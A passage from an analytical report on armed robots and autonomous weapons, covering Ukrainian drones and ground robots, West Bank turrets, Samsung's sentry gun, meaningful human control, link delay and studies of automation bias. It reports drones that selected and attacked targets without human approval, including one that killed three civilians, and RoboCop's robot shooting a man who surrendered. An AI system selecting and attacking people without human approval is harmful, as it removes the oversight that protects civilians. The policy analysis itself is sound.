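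Even a strong treaty would probably not have applied to the robot that killed Micah Johnson, because a person chose him and set off the charge. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves out drones that only fly their own route or lock on to a target someone has already picked, and software that only recommends targets to a person.

It makes sense to draw the line here because a treaty that covered every remotely operated weapon would include most military drones, and few states would sign it. But the line also leaves out systems in which software suggests a target and a tired operator approves it within seconds. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants might cover such a system if the operator hadn't really made the decision, because its general duty of meaningful human control applies to the use of force and not to a type of weapon.

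The CCW, too, applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but expressly excludes riots and other isolated violence. Governments could give a new protocol a wider scope, but the negotiations have concentrated on the laws of war. The negotiators also use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which might let police argue that the rules do not cover an autonomous robot with a Taser. Directive 3000.09 does cover non-lethal force, but it does not apply to city police.

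A treaty could still affect police indirectly. The ICRC's wording would ban developing anti-personnel autonomous weapons as well as using them, so companies would have fewer military designs to adapt for police. One of the ICRC's reasons for a ban is that these weapons could spread to law enforcement. But governments sometimes let police use weapons that they deny to soldiers. The tear gas that a police robot fired into the hotel room in Lubbock is one example. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare but allows it for riot control.

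## Where autonomy enters a remotely operated robot

Both sides of the argument about armed robots rely on the distinction between remote operation and autonomy. This distinction is why experts did not count the Dallas robot as an autonomous weapon, and why the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover remotely operated drones.

A remotely operated robot can still do a great deal by itself. Engineers usually automate one function at a time, and each change leaves the operator a little less to decide. The distinction between remotely operated and autonomous robots is worth relying on only if the operator still decides whom to hurt, and if someone outside the police or army can check this.

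### Steering

Ukraine's most common attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator flies by watching video from the drone's camera. They are difficult to fly because the operator has to control tilt, turn and power by hand. Front-line operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put the success rate of most missions with cheap FPV drones at only 10 to 15%. Even highly skilled operators manage only 30 to 50%. A consumer drone such as the DJI Mavic is much easier to fly because software keeps it steady.

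This kind of help leaves the important decisions to the operator, who still chooses the route and the target, and may choose more carefully with fewer other tasks to handle. It also lets more people use the weapon, which is one reason an army short of trained operators wants it. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

In the next step, software flies the whole route. American police are adopting this quickly through "drone as first responder" programmes, which send a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. The drone takes off from a launchpad, which may be on the roof of a city building, and flies itself to the scene. The FAA normally requires a pilot to keep a drone in sight, so police need a waiver. The FAA granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it made the process faster. Lipton found from a public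 records release that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers under the new process by February 2026. That figure includes fire departments and other emergency agencies, and not all agencies with waivers have started a programme.

Because nobody has to steer these drones, one operator can look after several. *5 changes that will define the next generation of DFR* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, expects police to add drones without adding an operator for each one. This is a manufacturer's aim, but police have reason to share it because operators cost money.

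Several drones can share an operator with little harm while they carry only cameras. If one carried a Taser, its operator would have to stop watching the others to judge a threat properly. That could work if the others were flying home, but not if two of them had found people with knives. Police might then be tempted to let software handle more of the encounter.

An armed drone would also reach many people who pose no danger. In Chula Vista, California, police drones often go to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music, according to an analysis that Lipton cites. No police force is known to send armed drones to such calls. But Axon, which once planned a Taser drone, already sells police much of the technology to get an armed drone to the scene, and has told investors that its first-responder drone business is among its fastest-growing.

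Ground robots are harder to automate than drones because they have to get past rubble, holes and mud. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that operators still drive most military ground robots remotely, and that autonomy so far tends to be limited to particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. But a Ukrainian tank officer with the call sign Afghan told the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that modern ones "can move on their own". Both could be right if some robots can follow a route over easy ground, but RAND's description probably fits more of the robots in use.

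### When the link drops

An operator can't control a robot without a working link, and in Ukraine each army tries to disrupt the other's links. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukraine's own drones. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it.

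Somebody has to decide in advance what the robot will do when no operator is controlling it. It could stop, return, keep moving or keep attacking. A police ground robot can stop where it is, which is usually safest, but a drone has to land or fly home.

VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems on Ukrainian drones, has a cruise mode for flying through jamming. When jamming starts, the operator switches the mode on, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. The operator then takes over again and looks for a target, so the software doesn't choose what to attack in this mode.

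Ukraine's armed ground robots had less help of this kind when the BBC reported on them. Devdroid, a Ukrainian company that built hundreds of them last year, was still developing a way for its robots to return after losing contact with their operators. A robot that drives itself back with a loaded machine gun should be fairly safe, as long as the gun can't fire without a command.

### Finding and ranking targets

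A tired operator can easily miss a camouflaged soldier on a small screen. Target-recognition software searches the video for patterns it has learned and labels what it finds, for example as a truck, tank or person. CSIS reports that its usual range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre. One Ukrainian module, ZIR, is the size of a bar of soap and can identify infantry, armoured vehicles, and civilian cars and minivans. According to the Lowy Institute, Devdroid has put similar software on its ground robots, which uses several cameras to help operators notice people farther away.

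The operator still has to decide whether to attack what the software has marked, but the software affects which people the operator considers. The operator may not notice someone the software fails to mark, and may trust a wrong label.

In an interview with GZERO Media, a researcher on the war described cases in which software identified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the Ukrainians concluded that a person had to confirm each target. Afghan gave the BBC a similar reason, saying that robots can misidentify people or attack a civilian.

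This is a better guarantee of human control than a promise to behave ethically, because an army already wants to avoid shooting its own soldiers. But it may not last. If the software became clearly better than operators at telling the two sides apart, safety would become a reason to rely on the software instead. The software would still have to recognise civilians and fighters who had stopped fighting, which is much harder.

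Software that ranks targets would take more of the decision away from the operator. It could recommend which threat to deal with first, based on how dangerous each seems and how close it is to friendly troops. This would help an operator who has a few seconds to choose among ten possible targets. But an operator who sees the targets one at a time, already in order, may do little more than approve them. CSIS describes ranking as something AI can do, but adds that in early 2025 the software on Ukrainian drones was limited to recognising and tracking objects. So ranking by the drones themselves was still mostly a plan.

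### Following a person

Once the operator has picked someone, software can keep the camera or weapon pointed at them. Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, and people used it to film athletes. The company later adapted it for military drones. The drone it developed using lessons from Ukraine is also meant for public safety agencies.

The operator chooses whom to follow and when to stop, but the software has to identify that person in every new frame. If two men in dark jackets cross paths behind a parked van, the software may start following the wrong one. An unarmed drone would then film a stranger, while an armed one might hurt him even though its operator had correctly picked the other man.

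Israel has put this kind of tracking on weapons it uses against crowds. In 2022 its army installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank, over a checkpoint in Hebron and on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. They fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, an Associated Press report published by Ynetnews, describes soldiers inside a guard tower firing at selected targets with the touch of a button. Michal Mor, chief executive of Smart Shooter, which makes the turrets, said that a soldier always chooses the target and the ammunition. The soldier can pick one person in a crowd and lock the turret onto a particular part of the body.

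### Aiming and choosing the moment to fire

The turret's software also helps to aim by correcting for wind, distance and speed, and it fires only when it has finished this calculation. The soldier therefore decides whom to shoot, but the software partly controls exactly when the turret fires.

The delay hardly matters if the calculation takes a fraction of a second, because a rifle also takes a moment to fire. But if the software waits several seconds for a clear shot, the person may have dropped the stone and turned away. The soldier would have to notice in time and have some way to cancel the shot.

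A good argument for letting software aim is that it could protect bystanders, as long as the operator has picked the right person and still has reason to shoot. Signals to and from Ukrainian drones can take two or three seconds, in which someone walking at normal speed covers roughly three or four metres. Software on the robot doesn't have this delay.

The Israeli army makes this argument for the turrets, saying they let soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid hitting bystanders. People in the Al-Aroub camp told the Associated Press that the turrets had repeatedly covered it in gas and fired without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, called the machine "even faster than the soldiers".

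Both accounts could be true. Accurate aim matters with sponge-tipped bullets, but gas drifts into people's homes no matter how precisely the turret fires it. So greater accuracy, as the army claims, doesn't resolve the residents' main complaint.

The army also told the newspaper Haaretz, in a statement quoted by Vice, that its trial did not include firing live ammunition by remote control. That restriction is a decision about how to use the technology. Lappin reports in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* that Smart Shooter sells a lightweight station that holds an ordinary assault rifle. The company advertises the station as giving "one shot – one hit capability", which is not a test result. Israel also patrols some borders with a robotic vehicle that carries machine guns, and has lined its fence around Gaza with radar and other sensors.

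### Finishing an attack without the operator

Jamming is often strongest near the target. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work out to about 200 or 300 metres, so an operator may lose the link to a drone just before it hits. Ukrainian companies solved this by letting the operator lock on from farther away. With VGI-9, one such system, the operator flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and selects it. Software then flies the drone into the target. The operator can make small corrections while the link works, but the drone will attack even if the link fails.

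A similar module from a company called The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. CSIS estimates that such systems raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Much of CSIS's information comes from soldiers and companies with an interest in the technology, so these estimates may overstate the benefit. But an army short of drones and operators would turn the technology down only if the benefit were very badly overstated.

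The operator still chooses the target, but can't always change the decision afterwards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 metres, or 36 seconds if the operator locks on from a kilometre away. The makers of ZIR advertise autonomous operation from up to three kilometres away, a distance that would take nearly two minutes to cover at that speed. The delay matters less when the target is a tank, but a soldier on foot might surrender in that time, or a civilian might come to help him.

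It seems fair to count a drone that finishes an attack on its own as a weapon whose target a person chose, at least when the time is short, since an artillery crew can't call back a shell either. The comparison fails if the drone changes targets on the way. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Its software had, in effect, replaced the target, and the drone could have killed someone standing by the debris without anyone intending it.

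Drones like these were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 with AI functions that year, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that their use has grown since. But *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that operators were still flying drones by hand as far as the target in June 2026.

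### Who gives the command to fire

Once software steers, tracks and aims, the operator may only have to pick the target and order the attack. Ukraine's armed ground robots are a good test of whether an army will keep people making those two decisions, because Ukraine has reasons to automate them. It badly needs soldiers, its enemy jams the links between operators and robots, and operators are prime targets.

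So far, human operators appear to have kept the decision to fire. Afghan told the BBC that a human makes that decision. DroneXL (2026) reports the same for every armed ground robot that Ukraine had deployed by March, and Il Post's *L'Ucraina sta mettendo migliaia di questi robot da guerra* (2026) also describes human pilots who decide whether to shoot. Much of this comes from the Ukrainian side and is hard to check from outside, but it is consistent with the best-known case, in which Ukrainian officers say a robot with a heavy machine gun defended a position for 45 days in 2025. Drones overhead watched for attackers and sent targeting information to a remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* adds that the robot needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours,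 so it did not hold the position entirely alone.

Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers. One unit that tried putting machine guns on them now uses them mainly for transport, Asia Times reports. But the number with weapons could grow quickly. Tencore built more than 2,000 ground robots for the army in 2025, and its director expected demand for around 40,000 in 2026, with at least 10 to 15% of them armed. That would be at least 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots, though the forecast comes from a company that sells them.

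Devdroid hopes to eventually build machines that travel to a position, watch for enemy soldiers, fight them "if necessary" and return by themselves. Such a machine would be an autonomous weapon system if a person did not approve each attack. It could use the same tracks, gun and cameras as a robot that waits for its operator.

### South Korea's sentry guns

Outsiders can find it hard to tell who gives the command to fire, even when a robot has drawn attention for years. The SGR-A1, Samsung's sentry gun for the North Korean border, has cameras, heat detectors and a machine gun that can hit people 800 metres away. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any person in the demilitarized zone as an enemy.

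Velez-Green thought reliable reports showed that the gun could also fire without a command while a person supervised it. He cited a university report for the US Navy, several news outlets, and a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's development team that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green took the remark to mean that the robot could make that decision itself. The remark is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same about a gun that can't fire on its own.

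Samsung denied that the SGR-A1 could fire on its own. In 2007 the company said that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 its spokesman said that the robots could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012), which had no reason to play down the danger, also described a gun that fires if a human grants the command. So the SGR-A1 probably needed an operator in normal use, but it isn't clear from public sources whether it also had an autonomous mode. Velez-Green pointed out that Samsung could hardly have admitted to such a mode after so much bad publicity.

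He argued that the gun should be able to fire by itself. One operator might have to watch several guns, and if attackers crossed the border in many places at once, the operator couldn't approve every shot in time. Even a short delay might let a sniper escape. This argument is reasonable for an invasion across empty land, but it also shows how giving each operator more machines can lead an army to take people out of the decision to fire. Police could face similar but weaker pressure if they armed drones and gave several to each operator, although they rarely face waves of attackers.

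Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis 2, shows how small the technical difference can be. It has several safeguards against accidental firing, but StrategyPage (2020) reports that most can be changed if a customer wants software to detect and shoot people. It is unclear whether one has ever shot a person this way.

### Drones that choose for themselves

Some drones in Ukraine seem to have already selected and attacked targets without human approval. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in June 2026 that ten drones had cut their links, searched for targets and attacked without anyone's approval in a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy said that human-piloted drones later flew over and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one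 truck", Tom's Hardware reports. He supplies drone technology, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. That ban is hard to reconcile with drones that software steers through the final stage, unless it only bars AI from choosing the target. Even this narrower ban leaves room for testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, although Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that nobody has reported deaths from them.

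The evidence is better for a Russian attack on July 6, 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A drone flying towards a petrol station crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station. When it arrived, its software was supposed to find the exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

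Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so nobody could have steered the drone by radio. They found a small Nvidia computer and said its code showed that the drone had been trained to recognise propane tanks. Ukraine is a party to the war, but part of its account has outside support. Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what it was. The reporters did not publish photographs of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

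This drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system because its software selected what to attack, although people had narrowed the choice to one petrol station. It is less clear that autonomy caused the deaths. The drone hit a wall on its way, which a human pilot might also have done, and people had chosen to send explosives to a place where civilians buy fuel. The software was programmed to find tanks, so the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people might not have covered the drone, but its proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would have covered it.

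Investigators could work out how the drone was controlled because it had no antenna and the Russians hadn't encrypted its computer. Finding an antenna on another drone wouldn't establish that a person chose the target, since the operator might have been watching while the software chose. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which also makes it harder for outsiders to inspect. Verifying that a person chose a target will probably require the robot's software settings and a record of the operator's commands.

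This table shows who does what in five of these systems, mostly according to their makers and users. "Unclear" means the published evidence conflicts or is too limited.

| Function | Automatically dispatched police drone | SGR-A1 | West Bank turrets | Ukrainian armed ground robot | Ukrainian drone with VGI-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Software | Fixed in place | Fixed in place | Mostly operator | Operator, then software |
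| Acting when the link drops | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | One maker is developing automatic return | Software holds course or finishes the attack |
| Finding possible targets | Unclear | Software | Unclear | Operator, helped by software on some models | Operator |
| Choosing the target | Carries no weapon | Operator, according to Samsung | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Following the target | Software on some models | Unclear | Software | Software on some models | Software |
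| Aiming | Carries no weapon | Unclear | Software | Operator, helped by software on some models | Software, with small corrections by the operator |
| Ordering the attack | Carries no weapon | Operator, according to Samsung | Operator | Operator | Operator, by locking on |
| Exact moment of firing or impact | Carries no weapon | Unclear | Software | Operator | Software |

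## Whether the person at the controls really decides

With most of these weapons, from Samsung's sentry gun to Ukraine's armed ground robots, a person appears to give the order to fire, but giving an order doesn't always mean making a decision. Firlej and Taeihagh report that American diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons said an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any.

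Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague, but engineers can't build a robot to meet a standard that nobody has defined. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that people who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, made the best-known attempt to define meaningful human control. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposes two conditions, and a system has to meet both.

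They call the first condition tracking. The system, which includes the operator and the screen as well as the machine, has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Checking this means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a robot that shocks a man holding a knife meets the condition only if it would not have shocked him for holding a phone.

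The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If the programmers know the software's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software, nobody meets the condition.

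The responsible person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a police chief who gives an armed robot to an untrained officer is responsible for that choice.

Under the theory, meaningful control doesn't depend on who presses the button. An operator can command every shot without having meaningful control, and an autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful control if commanders used it only where it would do what they had good reason to want. But Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a commander who deliberately uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both of the theory's conditions.

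The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system has to respond to them, so two people could accept it and still disagree about a particular robot.

### The two conditions in Lubbock

In Lubbock, an operator drove a robot onto a tear-gassed man. This is a good case for testing whether the person at the controls really decides, because the robot went where the operator sent it and no decisions were left to software. It might therefore seem clear that the operator decided.

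But obeying commands isn't enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as the intention to brake now, from the more distant purposes behind it. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones. In Lubbock, the close reason was to move the robot forward, but the distant purpose was presumably to arrest the man without hurting him more than necessary.

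To meet the tracking condition, the robot would have had to stop if the gas had affected the man too badly for him to get away. The robot couldn't detect this itself, so the operator had to see it on the screen, understand it and send a command in time. If the camera was pointing over the man's back, the operator might have driven on whether or not the man could get away. In that case, the operator would have commanded the robot without having meaningful control over it.

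Tracing requires someone to have understood what the robot would do to a person underneath it. That means knowing the robot's weight, where its tracks would press, whether the person could still breathe, and how long the video was delayed. An operator who had trained only on suspicious packages might know none of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

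### How far a person moves before the robot acts

Delay limits how well any remotely operated robot can respond to what a person does. Suppose the video reaches the operator 0.25 seconds late, the operator takes 0.75 seconds to notice something and press a button, and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the robot and set off the weapon. The person is walking at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary pace. These round numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a particular robot.

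Distance = walking speed × (video lag + reaction time + command lag)

= 1.4 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 1.75 metres

The next table keeps the reaction time the same and changes the link.

| Situation | Video lag | Reaction time | Command lag | Total delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer at the scene | None | 0.75 s | None | 0.75 s | 1.05 m |
| Robot with a fast link | 0.10 s | 0.75 s | 0.05 s | 0.90 s | 1.26 m |
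| Robot in the example | 0.25 s | 0.75 s | 0.25 s | 1.25 s | 1.75 m |
| Robot with a slow link | 1.00 s | 0.75 s | 0.50 s | 2.25 s | 3.15 m |

Most of the delay in the main example is the operator's own reaction time, which an officer at the scene has too. The link adds half a second, in which someone walking across the screen moves 0.7 metres. That is more than the width of a person, so a shot could miss them and hit whoever is behind them. The operator or software can aim ahead of the person, but that doesn't help if the person has dropped the knife during the delay.

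The delay also affects stopping. The robot that Dallas police used has a listed speed of about 1.6 metres a second. At that speed and with the same lags, it would travel about two metres between someone falling in front of it and the order to stop reaching it. At a quarter of the speed, it would travel half a metre. An operator who drives a robot towards a person can therefore make up for a mediocre link by going slowly, unless the person is running away.

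### A narrow picture and too many of them

A robot's camera shows less of the scene as the robot gets closer to a person. A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows an area about 3.5 metres wide at a distance of three metres, but only about 1.2 metres wide at one metre. A robot with a shock arm has to come close to use it, which is when the operator is most likely to lose sight of the person's hands or of someone coming to help.

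Picture quality may also matter. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian military cadets in 2024 on a task close to an operator's job. The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres away, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared, and used a mouse to aim and shoot. They were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

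In the first set of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. The cadets were much more likely to mistakenly shoot him when he had a camera than to mistakenly spare him when he had a rifle. Their decisions on these clips also look worse with lower-resolution video. In the second set, where a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone, resolution made little overall difference. The study didn't directly test the effect of resolution, so this is only a hint that sharper video would prevent mistakes.

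Poor sound causes a different kind of error. If the robot's motors drown out half of what a person says, the operator can mistake an explanation for a refusal. The operator can stop the robot and ask again, but only if there is time.

Extra cameras widen the operator's view but divide their attention. Someone who gives equal time to four camera feeds watches each for 15 seconds a minute, and will miss much of what happens in the other 45.

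Software can make this worse by finding more people to look at. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates this with human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. One person checking fifty targets in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each, without a break. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, warns that fast AI could overwhelm the people working with it, who might then hide their failures.

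### Whether operators follow bad advice

An operator with a clear picture and enough time may still leave the decision to software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It would apply to a drone whose software labeled a man's hand "gun", but not to a robot like the one in Lubbock, which gave no advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

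The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

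The first experiment had 135 participants. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, which had 423 online participants, they changed it in 67.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than chance. Participants reversed their decisions about the missile about as often as their answers. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their mind.

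It makes sense to listen to a competent partner when you are unsure. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who gave way had been less sure than those who didn't. But they were wrong to assume that the robot was competent. It had told them it could be wrong, and they saw no evidence that it was good at the task, yet in the second experiment they rated its ability well above their own. The robot's appearance made little difference. People gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of cases and to a plain machine with a text box in 65.1%, so a simple label on a police operator's screen might be persuasive too.

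The experiment made automation bias about as likely as possible, because participants had to rely on a fading memory and never learned whether they had been right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and gave them more information to judge by. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, which might be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

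In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers in 23% of rounds. With advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge become overconfident in AI before they learn its limits. These figures measure how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them, because switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

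That survey dates from 2022 and tested the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and differences between the groups are adjusted for, the estimates are about 8% and 18%. The two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials.

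Other recent studies with military participants also found less deference than Holbrook's team did. In the Australian experiment, some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces. Correct labels didn't significantly help the cadets, and wrong ones didn't significantly mislead them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none said they had followed the robot blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence, since people may not notice when advice has influenced them.

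The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. Shereshevsky says the study found no automation bias, but cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

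Differences in the participants and their tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real jobs. The Australian cadets could also watch the stranger, while Holbrook's participants could not look again at the symbol they were trying to remember. An operator with a good view of a suspect is closer to the cadets, and one with a dark, jerky picture is closer to Holbrook's participants.

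None of this rules out automation bias in a working police team. Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment couldn't test errors of omission, where an operator misses a danger because the software raised no alarm. They also cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a thousand correct labels has good reason to stop checking and will probably miss the next wrong one.

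Orders can also leave an operator with little to decide. A reader of Schneier's blog asked how the Israeli results fit with reports that operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision before any operator saw a target. Similarly, Horowitz and Kahn say an established practice of relying on automatic settings contributed to two accidents in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and three people died. They also blame other machine and human failures.

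### Training, delay and a second opinion

The evidence for training is indirect, but more encouraging than for any other remedy. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. But the academy selects its students, so training may not fully explain the difference. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, although they still followed bad advice less often after the study adjusted for this. Their training didn't make them better at accepting correct advice.

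Simply warning operators that software can be wrong is less reliable. The Australian cadets received such a warning and seem to have ignored the labels. The robot itself warned Holbrook's participants, who deferred to it anyway. A warning probably helps most when operators have another way to check.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only if they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants had to commit to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A forced delay is also risky when someone is about to be killed, so it suits a siege, where police can usually wait, much better than a school shooting.

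San Francisco's abandoned policy would have required a senior officer to authorise deadly force by robot. A second authoriser helps most if they judge independently. If each of two people would wrongly approve force in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But if they are looking at the same misleading picture, the second person may catch almost none of the first person's mistakes. People also defer to other people. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, even participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 24% of the time when a well-trained human analyst advised them, compared with about 20% when a well-tested AI did.

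Getting a second person to authorise force also takes time. If the answer takes five seconds, someone walking at an ordinary pace will have moved another seven metres, and the operator has to check again that the reason for using force still exists.

Better screens might help operators judge for themselves. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while young members of the public made almost no distinction. Information about reliability therefore seems useful to people who know how to use it. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in AI and trust in human officers, which is an improvement only if the AI deserves the extra trust. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs encourage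 people to check the advice independently.

A useful screen for a police robot could show how old the picture is, warn when the link slows down, and mark a label as uncertain instead of just printing "gun". None of these experiments tested such a display or the most obvious staffing rule, which is to give each armed robot its own operator and have a colleague watch the other cameras and listen.

Police could test these measures before arming a robot. They could repeat the Australian experiment with their own officers and robot, add different amounts of video lag, and count how often officers shoot a man holding a camera under each arrangement.

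## The ED-209 scene and the problem of recognising surrender

An operator or a program that has correctly identified an armed person still has to recognise if that person surrenders. The best-known illustration is a scene in Paul Verhoeven's 1987 film *RoboCop*, in which a robot called ED-209 kills a man who has already dropped his gun.

### The boardroom scene

The film is set in a near-future Detroit where a company, Omni Consumer Products (OCP), runs the police. Dick Jones, a senior executive, shows the board ED-209, a seven-foot robot with a cannon on each side. He says it can police the streets unaided and predicts that it will be the decade's "hot military product", according to Filmsite. To demonstrate an arrest, a junior executive named Kinney points a pistol at the robot as instructed. ED-209 tells him to put it down and gives him 20 seconds to comply. Kinney drops the pistol, but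 the robot growls, steps forward and keeps counting. Technicians try and fail to switch it off, and it shoots him dead.

OCP's chairman complains about the cost of the setback. Jones later says that he had a guaranteed military sale, with 25 years of spare parts, and asks who cares whether the robot worked. He also controls a street gang that robs half the city, so he profits both from crime and from selling machines to fight it. Criterion describes the film as a satire of Ronald Reagan's enthusiasm for free enterprise and privatisation.

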